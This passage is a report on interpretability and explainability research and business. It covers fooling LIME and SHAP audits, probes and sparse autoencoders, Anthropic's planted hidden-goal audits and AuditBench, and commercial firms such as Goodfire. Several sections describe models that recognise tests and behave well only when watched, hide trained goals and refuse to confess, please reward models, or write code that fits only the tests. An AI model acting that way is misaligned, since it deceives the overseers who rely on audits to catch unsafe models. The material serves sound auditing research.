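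Researchers soon proposed defences. *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) uses data generators to make copies that look more like real records, which makes them harder for the detector to pick out. Faculty's realistic Shapley values should help for the same reason. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) tests for the cheat directly by checking whether a model behaves differently on copies than on similar real records.

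A lender can also cheat without changing the model. SHAP compares an applicant with a reference sample of other people, and the lender can skew that sample. If a model adds 20 points to every woman's risk and half the sample are women, then sex accounts for 10 points of a woman's score. If 90% of the sample are women, it accounts for only 2. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) chose their samples more subtly, so that an auditor's statistical checks would be unlikely to detect the bias. Better copies don't prevent this kind of cheating, so the auditor has to draw the sample.

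An auditor with real applications can run simpler tests. One is to change "female" to "male" on an application and leave the rest alone. The result usually still looks real, so the dishonest model will probably treat it as real and approve it. Another is to compare refusal rates for men and women with similar incomes and debts, which requires no explanation method. Both tests require the lender to hand over its records and give access to the model it actually uses. The main weakness in the auditing arrangement is that the company under inspection often produces the explanation itself.

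### What a rough explanation is good for

Most faulty models are not disguised. The lender with the careless branch manager simply didn't know what its model had learned. A ranking of the variables by influence would probably have put the branch code near the top, and somebody in the office might have remembered why. It wouldn't have mattered much whether the code accounted for 15 points or 20.

There is some evidence that explanations help people notice when a model relies on the wrong feature. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to look for snow. When 27 graduate students first saw its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations,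 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of explanation on image models with planted shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. The explanations did poorly when the user didn't know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was faint, such as a blurred background. Shortcuts are easier to spot in a loan model because its input variables have names, and "branch code" is easy to notice on a list. A shortcut that combined five ordinary variables would be much harder to spot.

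Explanations can also reveal errors in the data when the model itself is fine. The lender's records put the refused applicant's debts at £15,000. Suppose that figure still includes a £7,000 loan she paid off last year. If the lender tells her that debts of £15,000 were a main reason for the refusal, she can send proof of the repayment, whereas she would have nothing to dispute if told only that she failed a credit assessment. In the earlier example, each £1,000 less debt cut her predicted risk by three points, so the correction would lower it from 70% to 49% and she would get the loan.

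To do that, she needs a true statement of which facts affected the decision and what values the lender had for them. She doesn't need exact Shapley values or the model's weights. She also needs the person who reads her reply to have the authority to overrule the model, which explanation software can't provide.

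## How does interpretability for alignment differ from enterprise explainability?

Enterprise explainability is used to explain individual decisions, such as why a model refused a particular applicant, while alignment researchers want to know whether a capable model has goals or knowledge that its behaviour does not reveal.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. On its existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers altered the model's internal numerical values to weaken this awareness, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

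### Why good reasons are not enough

A language model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could give the same answers to 1,000 test questions as a model that always behaves well. Attribution software such as PIZZA could show which words in each question mattered to the answer, but the explanations might also look the same for both models. If a model had no failures in 1,000 tests, we could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only in situations that it treats like the tests.

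Counterfactual explanations have a similar problem. The lender can try changing an applicant's income because it knows income is an input, but a tester would have to guess which change to a conversation would make the model treat the test as over.

The disguised loan model that fooled LIME and SHAP also behaved well only under inspection, but it was deliberately built to do so. During training, a language model can learn to recognise tests even if nobody intends it to.

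*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes explaining why a model made a particular decision from explaining how it solves a class of problems. Alignment researchers need the second kind of explanation because they want to predict what the model will do in untested situations, so most of them look for it in the model's internals.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values. To build one, researchers collect two kinds of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and run them through the model. They record the internal values at one layer for every token, then fit weights that separate the two kinds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the simplest version, which amounts to

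score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ + b

where xⱼ is the list of internal values at token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, *w* holds one learned weight for each value and *b* is a constant. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the request.

Probes are cheap to run because they use internal values that the model calculates anyway. Google DeepMind now uses them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the best probes did about as well as asking another language model to judge each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending the language model only the 8% of requests where the probe's result was least certain led to fewer errors than using either method alone, though the margins of error were wide.

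Long prompts caused trouble for probes that average scores across tokens. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A harmful passage of 50 tokens in a prompt of 100 gives an average of 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same passage gives an average of −0.98, so the probe misses it. One of the new designs avoids this dilution by using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average. None of the designs did much to stop attackers who kept adjusting their prompts until one worked.

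A probe for hidden goals would need labelled examples, and nobody has a collection of models known to have developed hidden goals on their own. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the model's internal values. For example, a probe might recover an applicant's sex from a loan model's internal values because sex is correlated with income, even if sex had no effect on the decision.

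### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is used to search for a network's learned features without anyone specifying them in advance. It is useful because a network can represent many more features than it has internal values at each token, so each value usually helps represent several features. The autoencoder converts these values into a much longer list, in which most entries are zero and each nonzero entry gives the strength of one learned feature.

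Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual objective as minimising

L = E[ ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z) ]

Here *h* is the list of internal values and *z* is the list of strengths that the autoencoder calculates from it. The matrix D turns the strengths back into internal values, and *b* is a constant. The squared term is the reconstruction error. Ω(z) is a penalty, often the sum of the strengths, that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

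Suppose there are only two internal values, *h* = (3, 3), and *b* is zero. The autoencoder has a horizontal feature (1, 0), a vertical feature (0, 1) and a diagonal feature (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild *h* from 3 units each of the horizontal and vertical features, or from about 4.24 units of the diagonal feature. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 3.0 for the horizontal and vertical features together and 2.12 for the diagonal feature, so training favours the diagonal feature.

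A person or another language model has to name each of the autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. The training objective also doesn't reward matching the concepts that the model actually uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how one concept can be split among several learned features, or how a specialised feature can partly replace a general one. So an auditor who finds the feature labelled "deception" inactive can't conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

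### Changing a feature to test its effect

Researchers can check whether a learned feature affects behaviour by changing it. They choose new strengths z′ and add only the difference to the model's internal values:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

They could instead replace *h* with the autoencoder's reconstruction, but the reconstruction is never perfect, so its errors would also affect the model. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and random edits of the same size don't have that effect, the edit caused the change.

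This is better evidence than a probe can give, but it can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, found by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, in which an edit works through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one internal value in a loan model, *u*, is 1 for men and −1 for women, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Another value, *v*, is always 0 in ordinary use, but changing it would change the decision. A researcher picks a direction that combines *u* and *v* equally, and moves a man's internal values along it until their position along it matches a woman's. This changes (u, v) from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Since *v* is no longer 0, the decision changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was already using this information about sex.

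Removing a feature can also wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. If the model has two routes to the same answer, its output may not change, because the other route can produce that answer instead.

### The search for a planted goal

It is hard to know whether any of these methods can find a hidden goal, because nobody knows for certain which goals a real model has. In 2025 Anthropic got round this by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking teams of researchers to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

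*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the goal of pleasing a reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. It then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide why.

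A chocolate recipe needs no explanation, and attribution would probably trace it to the words "dessert" or "recipe". The auditors had to work out that dozens of harmless or odd behaviours had a common cause, and that the model had learned what that cause was.

Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved it 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and for searching its training data were both key to solving the task. Anthropic had used the task while developing the agents, so they might do worse on a new problem.

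Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the fake documents, but failed with one whose training data didn't. The successful autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data. That could still help a laboratory audit its own model, but it would be less useful for finding a goal that no document describes.

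### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is partly in London, put much of its effort in 2024 into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were better than simpler methods at anything useful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

They trained detectors to spot harmful intent in users' requests, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 others that differed in content and style. They thought autoencoders might have an advantage on these unfamiliar examples. An ordinary probe can use every internal value, including ones that correlate with harm only in the training set. A detector that used a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn such shortcuts.

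The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector that used one learned feature couldn't fit the training data, and one that used about 20 could but did clearly worse than the ordinary probes on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information.

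The autoencoders did help to find faults in the training data. They showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have learned to look for brackets, just as the lender's model learned to use the branch code. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for shortcuts and poor-quality data.

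The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This test alone would not have persuaded it, but other groups had also found that autoencoders did badly at removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. In December 2025 the team also gave up its broader ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks. Google DeepMind now recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying the simplest method first. For Sonnet 4.5, the best method was to use a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in the model's internal values.

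The team still thinks autoencoders are good for discovering things nobody has thought to look for, which is close to Leap's argument for Disco. If a researcher already knows the question, collecting examples and training a probe is usually better.

### What changed in 2026

The case against relying on sparse autoencoders grew stronger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features. Lamsiyah and colleagues compared methods for controlling which language a model replies in. A method using a simple direction in the model's internal values scored 84.5, while one based on an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

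*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can fail on unfamiliar data when a network represents more features than it has internal values. It recommends keeping the sparse list of features but calculating it more carefully for each input, instead of using the autoencoder's learned shortcut.

AuditBench is a much larger test than the 2025 one, which used a single planted goal. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to Russia's interests, and taught them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and could then make ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent was right 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many text openings for the target to continue, which required no access to the target's internals.

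Five tools that used the model's internals did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with tougher training against confession. Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases, such as raising the agent's successes from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 with a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation. But the agent succeeded 15 times on that model with each of two tools that worked from outside it.

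The agent was part of the problem. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing answers that fitted only the tests. The autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have learned more from the same evidence. The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than goals that arise by themselves, because they come from brief extra training.

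### Turning internal values into words

The main new method of 2026 is the natural language autoencoder. It has the same basic plan as a sparse autoencoder, but it passes the information through ordinary text instead of a sparse list of numbers. One language model describes a set of internal values in words, and another tries to rebuild the values from the description. Training minimises

L = E[ ‖h − R(t)‖² ]

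where *t* is the description and R(t) is the reconstruction. Since nothing in this formula requires *t* to be readable or true, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the describing model to write summaries of texts.

The method soon helped Anthropic trace a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Anthropic to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

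Anthropic also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 knew it was in a test. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, such signs appeared in the descriptions for more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding work, the signs appeared in two of 50 transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Researchers can edit the descriptions to test for causation. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into internal values, and added the difference to the model's own values. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after random edits. As warned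 earlier, though, an edit can work by a route that the model doesn't normally use.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the 2025 exercise, agents with the new tool could find the planted goal without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general data didn't help. However, the describing model had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already been trained on the fake Oxford study. Its descriptions may have come partly from that training rather than from the internal values.

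Other researchers have raised this concern about the whole family of methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that the descriptions these tools produce often come from the tools' own knowledge, and that a reader with only the transcript can solve many of the tests used to judge them. The descriptions also contain many false details, although their broad themes are more reliable. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used the tools to compare altered models with the originals. They revealed most of the secret words that researchers had trained the models to conceal, but did worse than the best existing methods at detecting a more general kind of misalignment.

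Developers use the method anyway. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) write that it is now common in audits before release, and give examples from Anthropic's. Their own tests had mixed results. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own internal values than from the writing itself, so it held information that it did not report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the writing alone.

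Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could reveal when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped much. They also cite a finding that several methods for reading internal values were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A lender can answer that kind of question much more easily by changing the application and running the model again.

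### Two fields and three products

Alibi belongs to enterprise explainability, while leap-ie and Disco fit neither field neatly.

| | Alibi | leap-ie | Disco | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object studied | A customer's model | An image classifier | A table of data | A large language model |
| Question | Why did the model make this decision? | What has the model learned about each class? | What patterns are in the data? | Does the model have hidden goals or knowledge? |
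| Access needed | Often only predictions | The network itself | The data | Usually the internals, sometimes the training data |
| Test of success | The explanation predicts decisions in similar cases | The picture predicts a real weakness | The pattern holds in new data | The method finds a planted goal or predicts untested behaviour |
| User | Engineers, complaints staff | Developers of classifiers | Scientists | Safety researchers at AI companies |
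| Cost of a wrong answer | An unfair refusal or a complaint | A faulty model in use | A wasted experiment | The release of a dangerous model |

Disco is the furthest from alignment, although Leap describes it in interpretability terms. It uses its model only to learn about the data, whereas an alignment researcher can't discard the model, because its future behaviour is what matters.

leap-ie came closer, since it looked inside a network for what the network had learned, but its prototypes tended to miss the rare behaviour that interests alignment researchers.

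Errors in the two fields differ in the kind of harm they cause as well as the amount. If an Alibi explanation of a loan decision is wrong, the applicant may complain, and the lender can correct the decision. A scientist who follows up a false pattern wastes the money spent on an experiment. A safety researcher who wrongly reports that a model has no hidden goal may encourage a company to release it to millions of people, and the error might go unnoticed until the model acts on that goal.

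False alarms matter less in alignment than in business. A lender that sent every applicant three possible reasons, two of them wrong, would be breaking its duty to explain. An alignment auditor can use a tool that is wrong two times in three if they can check each lead. Anthropic used its natural language autoencoders this way, following up the descriptions with edits, other methods and searches of the training data.

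### Was science a safety aim?

Readers of Leap's 2023 launch post argued about how far commercial work would help alignment. One commenter strongly supported two of Leap's aims, making interpretability more relevant to the real world and getting it into regulation, but objected to the plan to speed up science. The commenter wrote that basic insights into models could make AI more powerful as well as safer, so the effects could be very good or very bad. To the commenter, presenting this as a safety aim looked like "possible safety washing", or using the good name of safety research to promote something else. The commenter added that much alignment work, including some of their own, was open to the same criticism.

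Leap Labs replied that the criticism might apply if the company were building state-of-the-art general systems, but that it wanted to use interpretability with narrow ones. The commenter said that narrow systems were not a concern, but that the methods might be. By the end of the exchange, the commenter thought that they and Leap agreed.

Leap's reply has held up fairly well, as there is no sign that Disco has helped anyone build more powerful general AI. The worry about methods is harder to settle because Leap has not published how it extracts patterns, though this secrecy also makes it harder for others to repurpose the technique.

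The commenter was right that science was not clearly a safety aim, since Leap's pitch no longer mentioned safety once science had become its whole business. The charge of safety washing is less convincing. A company trying to profit from a reputation for safety would have kept advertising it, and Leap had earlier published real interpretability work, including leap-ie's tests and PIZZA. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Rumbelow co-wrote with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, came out as late as January 2025. Still, philanthropic funders had provided or recommended about $425,000 for the company, and those who hoped its commercial success would pay for safety research have seen little result so far.

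The commenter also doubted that interpretability had produced much useful knowledge about the world. Leap replied with links to three examples, including Google DeepMind's work on pure mathematics. Leap's own best example since then is the effect of manganese on roots, but the first prediction tested on new plants failed, so the doubt is still reasonable on Leap's record alone.

### Testing interpretability in use

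Another reader of the launch post was more enthusiastic about the business. They argued that interpretability could help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can, only if it was in use and "stress-tested in prod [production] long before AGI comes around".

Google DeepMind's probes support this argument. The team designed new probes because it had to handle very long prompts, keep costs down and cope with huge numbers of harmless requests that looked a little like attacks. Anthropic's audits also support it, because researchers had a real fault to investigate, the unexpected replies in Russian, and could confirm its cause.

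But this testing took place at companies that had built the language models. Selling explanations to banks would have tested different things. If thousands of lenders had used Alibi for years, Seldon would have learned a lot about which explanations people understand and how often anchors contradict each other, but very little about whether a language model was concealing something, because few of the lenders' models would have been language models. Leap's scientific customers test whether patterns are true of crops or cells, which is even less relevant to whether a language model is concealing something.

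Live use also tests a method only against failures that somebody eventually notices. A bank learns that its loan model is bad when borrowers default. If a language model successfully hides a goal, no comparable failure reveals it, so researchers also need models like Anthropic's, in which researchers planted a goal and therefore know what an auditor should find.

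## Does anyone pay for tools that look inside models?

Some customers pay for these tools, but most of the publicly known money has come from investors. The main example is Goodfire, a San Francisco startup that studies the internals of other organisations' models and sells software for doing the same.

### $207 million raised, sales unknown

Goodfire began with a $7 million seed round. Less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the company's largest round, $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Leap's only reported venture round was $3 million.

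The February announcement names Arc Institute, Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners but gives no revenue. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, which introduces a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, gives the price of the company's software, Silico, as $1,000 a month for each business user. Research projects by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost a million dollars or more. To earn $10 million a year, Goodfire would need about 830 business users of Silico or ten projects at $1 million each.

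Silico is for people who train their own models. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model, looks for the learned features behind its predictions, and checks for faults such as too little training. Verdantix, a research firm, notes that businesses can install Silico on their own infrastructure. Customers who might object to sending their model's weights to a startup therefore don't have to.

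At least one large company outside science has used Goodfire's methods. In October 2025 Goodfire described a live system at Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, that detects personal information in text using probes built on sparse autoencoders. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* summarises a talk that contrasted working directly on a model in this way with the cost of having another language model judge every text. Google DeepMind put probes in Gemini for a similar reason. Buyers who want a cheap detector may not care whether it explains anything.

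### Reading a model of DNA

Goodfire's best-documented project is for Prima Mente. Goodfire presents the company as a customer but doesn't disclose a price. Prima Mente is at least partly British. The biotechnology news site GEN reports that the company started in 2022, has more than two dozen employees in London, San Francisco and Dubai, and is testing its model in a clinical study at 15 UK sites.

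That model, Pleiades, reads the loose fragments of DNA that circulate in blood. It has 7 billion parameters, and Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token stands for one letter of DNA or a methyl group, a chemical tag that helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease, using more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex.

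The classifier worked well, but Prima Mente couldn't tell which signals it was using. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that this was a practical problem because Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time to test them, and hoped for approval from the American medicines regulator.

In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a DNA fragment's length and methylation (its pattern of methyl groups), but were worse at recovering where in the genome it came from. Probes can't show what a model relies on, so the researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each learned feature affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted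 for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

Goodfire had expected methylation to dominate, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, which depend partly on how DNA was packed in the cell and how the cell died. A fragment of about 167 letters, for instance, is as long as the DNA wound around one protein spool plus a short connecting piece. Goodfire found that Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve that bends differently around such values. Its account is confusing, because Goodfire describes the curvature near 167 as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

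### Eleven measurements and 25 people

The researchers then tried to detect Alzheimer's without running Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate input variables for 81 people. If none of them were related to the disease, about 124 would still pass a 5% significance test by chance.

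To guard against this, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept only the variables selected at least 90 times. They used the eleven that remained in a logistic regression, a model simple enough to read. But every resample came from the same 81 people, so a strong enough coincidence in that group could still pass this check. The better test was on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them.

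The table shows how well the classifier ranked patients above healthy people (the AUC) with each set of input variables. The "cell types" row uses estimates of which cells the fragments came from.

| Input variables | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

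Fragment length probably carries some signal, since its whole interval is above 0.5. Its lead over the other two is less secure because the intervals overlap a lot. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's and 13 didn't, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person to rank. A single patient whose score dropped from the top to the bottom would lose 13 of those pairs, lowering the AUC by 0.083, which is more than the gain from adding methylation and cell types to fragment length.

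The result could also be an artefact. If clinics had stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage changed the fragments, the classifier could be detecting storage time. This is the same problem as the marked biopsy slides that leap-ie was meant to catch. Goodfire acknowledges that interpretability can't distinguish real disease from a quirk of data collection. The second cohort offers some protection, but OPTIMA is probably the long-running Oxford study of memory and ageing of that name, in which case both groups came from the same city.

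Goodfire also tried the classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. Goodfire takes this as evidence that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But the classifier could also fail on the Parkinson's data if the signal came from how the Oxford samples were handled.

It is hard to say how much of the discovery needed interpretability. Someone who knew the cancer research could have tried fragment length without looking inside Pleiades. Goodfire's description of its contribution as "hypothesis triage" seems fair, because the model's internals gave the researchers a reason to try fragment length before hundreds of other things. But in its funding announcement, Goodfire called the result the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, which was premature because it and Prima Mente are still validating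 the biomarkers.

### A huge model or a fresh one

Leap would have approached the same question by training a small model on a table, to keep out patterns from other data. Goodfire used Pleiades to choose what to measure and to set some of the cut-offs for fragment size, but its last step, a logistic regression, used lengths measured in the blood samples. This largely kept out such patterns too, because any difference the regression found between patients and healthy people had to be in the blood data.

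The advantage of a large pre-trained model is that nobody has to choose the columns first. Disco can find patterns only in the columns it receives, so a biologist would have had to summarise the 30 billion fragments of DNA in columns before using it. A biologist who followed the research on Alzheimer's would probably have calculated methylation and left out length, and Disco could not then have found the pattern in length. The table would also have had only 81 rows, and Leap recommends hundreds.

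But Goodfire's approach works only where somebody has already trained a large model on the right kind of data, as several groups have in genomics. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* describes work with Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the domains of life, and with Mayo Clinic on predicting which genetic variants cause disease. The Mayo project produced a free database of predictions for 4.2 million variants. A laboratory with measurements of 400 alloys in a spreadsheet has no equivalent of Pleiades to examine, but Leap can serve it for a few dollars. A million-dollar Goodfire project costs as much as about 180,000 Disco runs at the $5.50 in Leap's example.

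Leap has many possible customers who each pay very little, while Goodfire depends on the few organisations that can afford to train large models. Goodfire may also struggle to get repeat business from a discovery. Once Prima Mente knows that fragment length matters, it can measure fragment length without help. A monthly fee makes more sense for a team that keeps training new models and has to debug each one, which could be why Goodfire built Silico.

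### Why AI labs are hard to sell to

The developers of the largest language models have their own interpretability teams, such as those behind Google DeepMind's probes and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, so they are less obvious customers than they might seem. A lab's own staff can examine a model during training without negotiating access, and they know which faults worry their colleagues. Still, Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so a lab with its own team can also see value in an outside one.

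An outside seller also can't study a model without its weights. Goodfire recently argued that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than people had assumed, and reported that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its error by only 2.9%. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work but regretted that nobody outside the labs can tell whether it applies to models with secret designs. The writer still expected at least some of it to carry over.

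Goodfire has therefore done some of its research on open models. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used the institute's fully open models to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and test ways to fix it. Tracing behaviour this way requires the training data as well as the weights, and commercial labs rarely publish either. A company can develop and advertise a method on open models, but to use it on the most worrying models it still needs access from the labs that have them.

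Neuronpedia is a free website where anyone can look up learned features in open models, including some that Google DeepMind extracted from its Gemma 2 models. One feature listed there responds to references to Alzheimer's disease and research on it. Free features like this one would have been little help to Prima Mente, because they respond to text about the disease and can't reveal anything about blood.

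Free software threatens paid tools more than free features do. Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) released the program that runs Neuronpedia's services. The program can read and change a model's internal values at 34 standard points, and on one large open model it processes text more than 40 times as fast as Transformers, the usual free library. Neuronpedia has checked its output on more than 50 models. Lin expects people to use it through AI agents and suggests simply telling an agent to do so. An agent with a free engine is a rough substitute for Silico, which offers an agent and an engine for $12,000 a year.

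Goodfire can still charge for expertise. Its staff joined Prima Mente's team, worked out how to trace a diagnosis through several stages of an unusual model, and tested whether the signals held up in new patients. Free software doesn't do that on its own, though agents are getting better at it.

### OpenAI opens the door a little

OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are the closest we have to a test of whether a leading lab will buy interpretability from outside. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents caused security breaches inside and outside the company, including an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. While staff tried to work out why, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

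The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The price is weak evidence of sales, since a lab might pay that much to get the researchers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise.

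On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations whose staff would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor training runs and find faults in them. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

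Mowshowitz writes that this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though the terms he quotes don't mention payment. If he is right, it is the best evidence so far that a leading lab will pay an outside company for interpretability. It would also put Goodfire in an awkward position when judging OpenAI's safety, because OpenAI would be a customer that had recently tried to buy it.

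Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI is granting some access to the models and training data, which matters more than access to staff for a company that sells work on model internals.

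### Apollo Research and the British side

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, used to do more interpretability research. Its review of its first year listed an interpretability team alongside its evaluations and governance teams (Apollo Research, 2024). The team had published three papers, including one on a better way to train sparse autoencoders, and was beginning to explore tests for deception that would use a model's internals.

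Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is mostly evaluation and monitoring. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened when models were used inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo now also invites visitors to its website to try a product called Watcher. The site has a section on monitoring but none with interpretability in its name.

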